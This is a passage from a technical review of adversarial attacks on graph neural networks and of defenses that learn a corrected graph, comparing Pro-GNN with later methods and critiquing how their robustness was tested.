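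But tuning also made the GCN more robust, and the tuned Pro-GNN did no better than the tuned GCN on Cora. If the penalties had forced attackers to make many more changes, Pro-GNN should have stayed more accurate than the GCN at the same attack budget. Soft-Median-GDC is a better example of a defense that makes attacks harder, because attackers had to delete more edges and choose more node pairs from the same class, and the defense still kept some of its advantage over the GCN.

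A second argument is that an attack satisfying the penalties may be easier to notice, because changes to the large singular values alter the broad structure of the graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues credit the GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN papers with the idea that such changes are noticeable, but object that a defender who has never seen the clean graph doesn't know what its singular values should be. They also didn't require attacks to preserve the distribution of neighbor counts, because earlier work found that this requirement barely weakens an attack.

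The experiments by Jo and colleagues support that choice. They tested four statistical checks for signs of an attack, based on neighbor counts (two versions), links among a node's neighbors, and similarity between neighbors. They ran a PGD attack on Cora with four times the permitted budget, then picked the resulting edges that disturbed each check the least. This lowered the four scores by 64% to 100% but reduced the damage to accuracy by at most two percentage points. For two of the checks, the selected edges did more damage than the original attack.

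The checks also missed fairly large attacks. When the attacker selected edges this way, all four scores stayed near zero until the attack reached 5% to 12% of the edges, and none was statistically significant below 10%. Simple limits on visible changes therefore make attacks only slightly harder, at least on Cora.

A learned check is harder to evade. Jo and colleagues trained a model, LEO, to distinguish edges in the attacked graph from random pairs of unconnected nodes. During training, LEO drops the edges that look least genuine, so it doesn't need the clean graph. It combines an ordinary GNN, a GNN with a learned graph, and a direct comparison of the two nodes. On Cora, it scored 0.89 against Metattack, compared with 0.84 for feature similarity alone. Attackers had less success minimizing a noticeability score based on LEO than one based on the four statistical checks.

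This is the best evidence for the argument about noticeability, but it supports learned detection more than Pro-GNN's fixed assumptions. A defender also couldn't compute the noticeability score, only LEO's ranking of the edges, because the score measures how well LEO separates original edges from false ones and so requires knowing which are which. Jo and colleagues did not test whether attacks that defeat Pro-GNN are easier to detect than attacks on a GCN, so that part of the argument remains open.

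### Attacks on the features

Pro-GNN's smoothness term also depends on the features being correct, which Jin and colleagues assume explicitly. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, study attacks that change the features. They leave edge attacks as an open problem, so their result does not explain why Pro-GNN fails against them.

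It does reveal a gap in the smoothness term, however. Mafi and colleagues simplify the GCN by removing its nonlinear steps and limit the total squared change to the features. They prove that a worst-case attack then has the form

$$x_i\ \rightarrow\ x_i+c\sqrt{d_i}\,w_1,$$

where dᵢ is the number of neighbors of node i plus one, w₁ is the feature direction to which the trained weights respond most strongly, and the budget determines c. On Cora, this kind of attack lowered an ordinary GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 16.0%.

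Pro-GNN's smoothness term divides each node's features by √d, where d is the node's degree, before comparing neighbors. If d included self-loops, the attack would shift every node's scaled features by the same amount, cw₁. The shift would cancel when the term subtracts neighbors' features, leaving each edge's penalty unchanged. Pro-GNN leaves self-loops out of d, so the shift cancels only approximately, most closely for nodes with many neighbors. Mafi and colleagues did not test Pro-GNN, but the formulas imply that this attack would barely change its smoothness penalty.

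## Later defenses that learn the graph and how they were tested

Since 2020, researchers have changed almost every part of Pro-GNN, and some newer methods recover much more accuracy after Metattack. The tests have changed less, and most papers still run Metattack and Nettack against an undefended surrogate, then train the new defense on the altered graph. *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an adaptive attack, but the attack begins only after the most complicated part of the defense has finished. The papers that introduced UPGNN, TAGR and a higher-order version of Pro-GNN report no adaptive attack.

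### Counting longer paths

Pro-GNN's distance term keeps the learned graph close to the one the defender received, which also protects the false edges in it. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning*, replace that term with

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3}\eta_k\,\|\hat S-\hat A^k\|_F^2$$

and keep Pro-GNN's other penalties. Ŝ and Â are the learned and received graphs with self-loops, normalized as in a GCN, and the defender chooses the weights η. Each entry of Â² adds up the two-step paths between two nodes. Papers in the same community usually share neighbors, so several paths connect them, while a false edge is often the only link between its two ends.

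The earlier graph of two triangles joined by a false edge shows the effect:

| Pair | Entry in Â | Entry in Â² |
|---|---|---|
| True edge 1–2 | 0.333 | 0.306 |
| True edge 1–3 | 0.289 | 0.265 |
| False edge 3–4 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| No edge 1–4 | 0 | 0.072 |

Squaring Â halves the weight of the false edge but lowers the weights of the true ones by only about 8%. A learned graph that stays close to Â² will therefore give the false edge much less weight.

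This works only if the false edge stands alone. If the attacker instead moves node 3 into the other triangle, as in the earlier example, the graph consists of two fully linked groups. In a fully linked group of k nodes, every entry of Â is 1/k, and multiplying the matrix by itself leaves it unchanged. All three terms then have the same target, and none of them exposes the move.

Yang and colleagues justify the method using the eigenvalues of Â, which lie between −1 and 1. Squaring Â turns an eigenvalue of 0.9 into 0.81 but one of 0.3 into 0.09, so higher powers preserve broad patterns and suppress fine ones. The nuclear norm has a similar bias, so an attacker whose edges fit the broad patterns could probably get past both.

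They also prove that adding an edge between nodes of different classes, or deleting one between nodes of the same class, increases the average feature difference around a node. The proof assumes that all nodes of a class have identical features, in which case a classifier could label every node correctly without using the graph.

The tests follow the 2020 design, with Metattack, Nettack and random edges on Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs. At a 25% Metattack rate, the new method scored 71.5% on Cora and 70.8% on Citeseer, each 1.8 points above Pro-GNN. On Polblogs it scored 83.0%, about 20 points above Pro-GNN. Polblogs is much denser, so its true links probably have many supporting two-step paths, which would explain the larger gain.

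The GCN and Pro-GNN accuracies in the paper's Cora table match the 2020 results to the decimal, with the better of Pro-GNN's two versions shown at each attack rate. Yang and colleagues probably copied these numbers, so the comparison depends on the 2020 results being reliable. When they used one power of Â at a time, the first power worked best at low attack rates and higher powers worked best at high rates. The method gains little when the attack is small. At a 10% rate, its lead over Pro-GNN was at most 0.6 points on all three graphs.

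### Learning the graph without labels

Pro-GNN uses the classification loss to decide which edges to keep, but this loss provides little information about most of the graph when few nodes are labeled. UPGNN, which Shen, Shi and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Deep Graph Structure and Embedding Learning*, keeps Pro-GNN's penalties but replaces the classification loss with one that needs no labels.

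UPGNN's GNN computes an embedding hᵢ for each node, a short list of numbers that summarizes the node and its surroundings. The new loss rewards embeddings that help distinguish the features xⱼ of a node's real neighbor from the features xⱼ′ of a randomly chosen node. For each neighbor, training tries to increase

$$-\log\!\big(1+e^{-D(h_i,x_j)}\big)-\log\!\big(1+e^{D(h_i,x_{j'})}\big),$$

where D is a learned score that should be high for real neighbors. The quantity estimates the mutual information between an embedding and a neighbor's features, or how much one reveals about the other. Neighbors with similar embeddings count for more, which may limit the influence of false ones. Another part of the loss makes the learned edge weights agree with the similarity of the embeddings. Labels come in only at the end, when a logistic regression learns to classify the finished embeddings.

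Shen and colleagues do not include Pro-GNN in their Metattack table. But their GCN results match those in the 2020 Pro-GNN paper, and they say they took some baseline results from earlier papers. Comparing their results with Pro-GNN's 2020 results is therefore reasonable if all the methods used the same attacked graphs. The next table makes that comparison and includes the higher-order method. Pro-GNN's Polblogs results come from the version without feature smoothness.

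| Graph and method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Pro-GNN | 83.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 69.7 |
| Cora, higher-order | 83.4 | 82.8 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 73.3 | 71.5 |
| Cora, UPGNN | 83.6 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 74.2 | 72.6 | 71.4 |
| Polblogs, Pro-GNN | 93.2 | 93.3 | 89.4 | 86.0 | 79.6 | 63.2 |
| Polblogs, higher-order | 94.2 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 86.8 | 83.0 |
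| Polblogs, UPGNN | 95.6 | 94.4 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 74.8 | 68.2 |

On Cora, UPGNN is about four points behind Pro-GNN at a 5% perturbation rate and slightly ahead at 25%. The earlier comparison between joint and two-step training showed a similar pattern, with the classification loss helping most when the graph was mostly intact. On clean Cora, UPGNN does much better than two-step Pro-GNN, which scored only 73.3%, so the label-free loss seems to protect much of the useful structure that Pro-GNN's penalties would otherwise remove. Shen and colleagues also offer a faster version, AUPGNN, which decomposes a small matrix instead of the full N by N one.

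STABLE, SUBLIME and SG-GSR also learn mainly from the data itself instead of labels, but they drop Pro-GNN's low-rank penalty. STABLE learns an embedding for each node, deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar embeddings and adds edges between similar ones. SUBLIME learns a new graph whose embeddings agree with those from a reference graph, which starts as the original and changes slowly during training. SG-GSR selects part of the attacked graph that looks clean and uses it to train a model that evaluates the remaining edges.

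Wang and colleagues report results for STABLE and SG-GSR under a 25% Metattack. The no-graph baseline comes from the 2020 tests.

| Graph | No-graph baseline | Pro-GNN | STABLE | SG-GSR | SG-GSR's lead over no graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 62.1 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 77.8 | 15.7 |
| Citeseer | 63.8 | 69.0 | 65.6 | 72.7 | 8.9 |
| Polblogs | 51.8 | 63.2 | 80.0 | 87.8 | 36.0 |
| Pubmed | 84.1 | 86.8 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 3.1 |

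SG-GSR has the best result on every graph. On Cora under Metattack, it keeps about three quarters of what a GCN gains from the clean graph, compared with about a third for Pro-GNN.

STABLE's rank is less certain. It ties with Pro-GNN on Cora in this table, but in the GSLB benchmark it beat Pro-GNN by 15 points at a 20% rate. The Pro-GNN column again matches the 2020 results, which GSLB could not reproduce on Cora, so a newer defense can look much better than Pro-GNN or no better, depending on which Pro-GNN results are used. Both GSLB and this table use transferred attacks, so neither tests STABLE against an attacker who knows how it chooses edges.

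### Repairing the graph once

Goel and Kanniainen (2026), in *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, argue that a fixed repair before training can replace the learning of a dense graph. Their method, TAGR, links each node to a few nodes that have similar features but no existing edge to it. The weight of a new edge is

$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\delta_{ij}^2}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}\Big),$$

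where δᵢⱼ is one minus the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features. The scale σᵢ is the distance from node i to one of its nearest neighbors in feature space. If many papers use nearly the same words as paper i, σᵢ is small, and only very similar papers get a strong link to it.

TAGR also multiplies the weight of each existing edge by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, so it never removes an edge completely. The factor depends mostly on feature similarity, with smaller contributions from shared neighbors, local clustering and the difference in neighbor counts. The result is a sparse graph that an ordinary GNN can use, so TAGR avoids most of Pro-GNN's memory problem.

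Goel and Kanniainen test the method by adding or deleting random edges. With 90% extra edges on Cora, almost half the edges are false, but the GCN's accuracy falls only from 79.9% to 67.9%. In the 2020 tests, a 25% Metattack lowered a GCN's accuracy by 36 points. The two tests used different numbers of labeled nodes, but the gap is large enough to show that results under random noise are a poor guide to results under a deliberate attack.

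TAGR raises the GCN's accuracy on the noisy Cora graph to 72.3%, and adding the similarity edges without reweighting the old ones gives the same result. RS-GCN, which learns its repair, reaches 74.8%. TAGR is more useful when edges are missing. With half of Citeseer's edges deleted at random, it raises the GCN's accuracy from 61.9% to 66.4%.

An attacker who can only change edges has little control over the links TAGR adds, because these depend almost entirely on the features. The reweighting is easier to exploit, because an attacker could link papers on different topics that share many words, and TAGR might then strengthen those false edges. The TAGR paper's tests use random edges, so they do not cover this attack.

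### Generating extra nodes

RGDM leaves the attacked edges in place. It generates artificial labeled nodes, links them to existing nodes and trains a GNN on the enlarged graph. This gives the GNN more labels and more paths that the attacker did not choose.

The method has four steps:

1. An autoencoder compresses each node's features and neighborhood into a short vector. A learned mask switches off edges that look unreliable, so that they do not affect the neighborhood part of the vector.
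2. A decoder learns to reconstruct the node's features and edges from the vector. To save time, it first predicts which clusters of nodes the node links to, and then which members of those clusters.
3. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into new vectors for a requested class. The decoder converts these into artificial nodes with features and edges.
4. A GNN trains on the original attacked graph plus the artificial nodes. Any GNN will do, including Pro-GNN and SG-GSR.

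The autoencoder also has a low-rank penalty, but it applies to the matrix of vectors, Z, instead of the adjacency matrix. The penalty is the sum of all but the r₀ largest eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, so it does not shrink the strongest patterns, while Pro-GNN's nuclear norm shrinks every singular value. Because Z has far fewer columns than rows, computing the penalty is much faster than decomposing an N by N matrix. Training the autoencoder took 153 minutes on Pubmed and 452 minutes on ogbn-arxiv, which is too large for Pro-GNN.

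Wang and colleagues prove an error bound for a linear classifier on fixed vectors, but they state that the bound does not cover the GNN trained at the end. The evidence for the complete method is experimental. Under a 25% Metattack on Cora, RGDM raised the accuracy of the GCN from 47.5% to 61.4%, Pro-GNN from 69.7% to 72.3%, and SG-GSR from 77.8% to 79.1%.

The GCN gains the most from RGDM, 14 points, but still scores below the 2020 no-graph baseline on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. In the best combination, SG-GSR with RGDM, most of the robustness comes from SG-GSR, and RGDM adds one to three points.

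The component tests show that a generator can easily lower accuracy. DoG, an earlier diffusion method without a defense against false edges, reduced SG-GSR's accuracy on the attacked Cora graph from 77.8% to 75.6%. Adding the edge mask raised it to 76.6%, and adding the low-rank penalty raised it to 77.4%. Only the full method, with RGDM's own decoder, beat the 77.8% that SG-GSR reached without artificial nodes.

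### RGDM's adaptive test

In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the generator, the edge mask, the low-rank penalty and the SG-GSR classifier. After RGDM generates the artificial nodes, the attacker changes edges in the enlarged graph, including edges of the artificial nodes. The attacker can make as many changes as a 25% attack makes to the original graph, which is 1,267 on Cora. SG-GSR then trains on the altered graph.

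Wang and colleagues ran two versions of the attack. One uses Metattack's procedure on the finished graph, and the other also passes gradients through the edge mask. Because the mask is either on or off, it gives no useful gradient, so the attack treats it as a smooth function when computing derivatives. The table compares both versions with the ordinary 25% Metattack, which changes the graph before RGDM runs.

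| Graph | SG-GSR, ordinary | With RGDM | SG-GSR, adaptive | With RGDM | SG-GSR, through mask | With RGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8 | 79.1 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 76.9 |
| Citeseer | 72.7 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| Polblogs | 87.8 | 88.8 | 84.7 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| Pubmed | 87.2 | 88.6 | 84.9 | 87.2 | 84.6 | 86.3 |

RGDM keeps its advantage on all four graphs. But its lead over SG-GSR is larger under both adaptive attacks than under the ordinary one. On Cora, the lead grows from 1.3 points to 3.0 and 2.4. An attack that exploited RGDM's weaknesses should shrink the lead, as happened with Pro-GNN's lead over a GCN.

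The timing of the attack may explain this. The attacker uses the whole budget on the finished graph, so the generator presumably learned from a clean one. In a real poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the defender trains the autoencoder and diffusion model on it, so false edges could corrupt the artificial nodes. The adaptive test lets the attacker tamper with the generator's output but not with its training data, although tampering with the training data is harder to defend against.

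The gradients also cover only part of the method. Wang and colleagues say that knowing the diffusion model does not mean that the attack differentiates through its sampling process. They describe the attack as optimizing Metattack's surrogate but don't explain whether it takes gradients through SG-GSR's edge selection.

A full attack would be difficult to run because retraining the autoencoder after each of the roughly 11,000 changes in a 25% attack on Pubmed, at 153 minutes each time, would take more than three years. An attacker would need shortcuts like those used against Pro-GNN, such as training several copies of the generator on the clean graph and looking for edges that mislead most of them. The RGDM paper doesn't describe any such shortcuts, or the other improvements that Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend, such as Meta-PGD and a replacement for the cross-entropy loss.

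The high accuracies are another reason for caution. In the 2022 study, the best poisoning attacks brought a tuned GCN down to the no-graph baseline on Cora with a budget of about 8% or less. SG-GSR with RGDM is still roughly 15 points above that baseline at a budget of 25%. The defense could be much better or the attack much weaker, and the test can't distinguish between the two. Wang and colleagues conclude only that RGDM resists the attacks they tried at this budget.

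### The shared attacked graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from their attacks on the GCN and the seven defenses. They suggest testing any new defense on these graphs as a "unit test" before designing a new attack, which takes more work. The collection has 2,700 graphs, according to *GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026).

For poisoning, the developer trains the new defense on each altered graph and measures its test accuracy. For evasion, the developer trains it on the clean graph and tests it on the altered ones. The result is the lowest accuracy at each budget. The test requires no gradients or attack code, so it works even for a defense with many random or non-differentiable parts, such as RGDM.

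As with any attack, the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A defense that scores low on any of these graphs is weak at that budget, because a real attacker could produce the same graph. A high score is much weaker evidence of robustness, since the search that produced these graphs did not involve the new defense. A developer could even adjust a defense until it scores well on these graphs without making it more robust to other changes.

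Pro-GNN did slightly better than a GCN on poisoned Cora graphs made to attack the GCN. It lost that advantage only on graphs made to attack Pro-GNN itself.

The poisoned graphs made against Pro-GNN are especially useful for testing other defenses, because no other transferred graphs did more damage to the remaining six defenses. The search for these graphs started from an attack on a GCN and ignored Pro-GNN's nuclear norm, so little steered it toward edges that would harm only Pro-GNN.

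GPromptShield adapts a pretrained GNN to a new task by adding small learned vectors to the node features. Song and colleagues tested it on the shared graphs made against GCN-SVD, GRAND, GNNGuard and GCN-Jaccard. With five labels per class and one common type of pretraining, their best method scored between 63% and 66% on all of these graphs, while an older method, GPPT, scored between 20% and 47%.

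This is a better test than Metattack alone, but the selection leaves out the graphs made against Pro-GNN and includes those made against GCN-SVD, which transfer poorly. The GNN had also trained on clean graphs beforehand, an advantage that defenders against poisoning usually lack. The comparison has no baseline without a graph, which would have helped show how much the attacked graph contributed, since the best method gets part of its training signal from a classifier that uses only features.

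GPromptShield does not learn a corrected graph. The higher-order method, UPGNN, TAGR and RGDM do, but their papers describe no tests on the shared graphs, so there are no scores to compare with Pro-GNN's. These graphs come from small citation networks that all four methods can handle, and testing on them would take far less work than designing a new attack.

### The benchmark of May 2026

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues is the largest recent attempt to standardize these tests. It comprises 453,461 training runs, about 78% of which were used to choose model settings. Each attack had 50 targets, chosen to include nodes with many neighbors, nodes with few, and nodes with confident and uncertain predictions. The attacker could make one to five changes per target. The benchmark omits Pro-GNN but includes GARNET, which builds a new graph from the original's main patterns before training a GCN.

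The table shows the average share of targets misclassified on the three citation graphs. Lower is better.

| Model | One change | Five changes |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended models | 27.8% | 52.2% |
| RGCN | 28.8% | 55.6% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 24.8% | 50.9% |
| ElasticGNN | 23.4% | 43.9% |
| GCORN | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| GRAND | 20.3% | 40.9% |
| GARNET | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| RUNG | 18.8% | 33.2% |
| GNNGuard | 5.5% | 17.6% |

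Of the eight defenses, GARNET ranks third with one change per target but sixth with five changes. Its advantage over undefended models shrinks from nine points to seven.

Most of these attacks are transferred, because Ngo and colleagues assume that neither side knows the other's model or strategy. Leaving out fully adaptive attacks, which must be designed separately for each defense, also makes a benchmark of this size possible.

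One of their results suggests that the attacks are far from the worst case for GARNET. They included a simple baseline, L¹D-RND, which chooses edges using node features and neighbor counts, without computing gradients. It ranked last on average against undefended models on the citation graphs, but was the second most effective of the seven attacks against GARNET. FGA, a gradient attack that did well against undefended models, was the second least effective against GARNET. Gradients from an undefended surrogate are apparently a poor guide to GARNET's weaknesses, and an attack that used GARNET's own structure might do considerably more damage.

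Ngo and colleagues ran one attack, PR-BCD, with gradients from the defended model and found only marginal differences from the version with a fixed surrogate. Knowing the defense could still help an attacker, but the attacker may first have to replace or remove parts of it to get useful gradients, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did with Pro-GNN's nuclear norm.

The benchmark's measure can also give a good score to a defense that ignores the graph. Ngo and colleagues select only targets that the model classifies correctly before the attack, then count how many predictions change. On Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted every edge, so no evasion attack changed any prediction and its misclassification rate was zero. A classifier that uses only node features would get the same score, however inaccurate it was on the clean graph.
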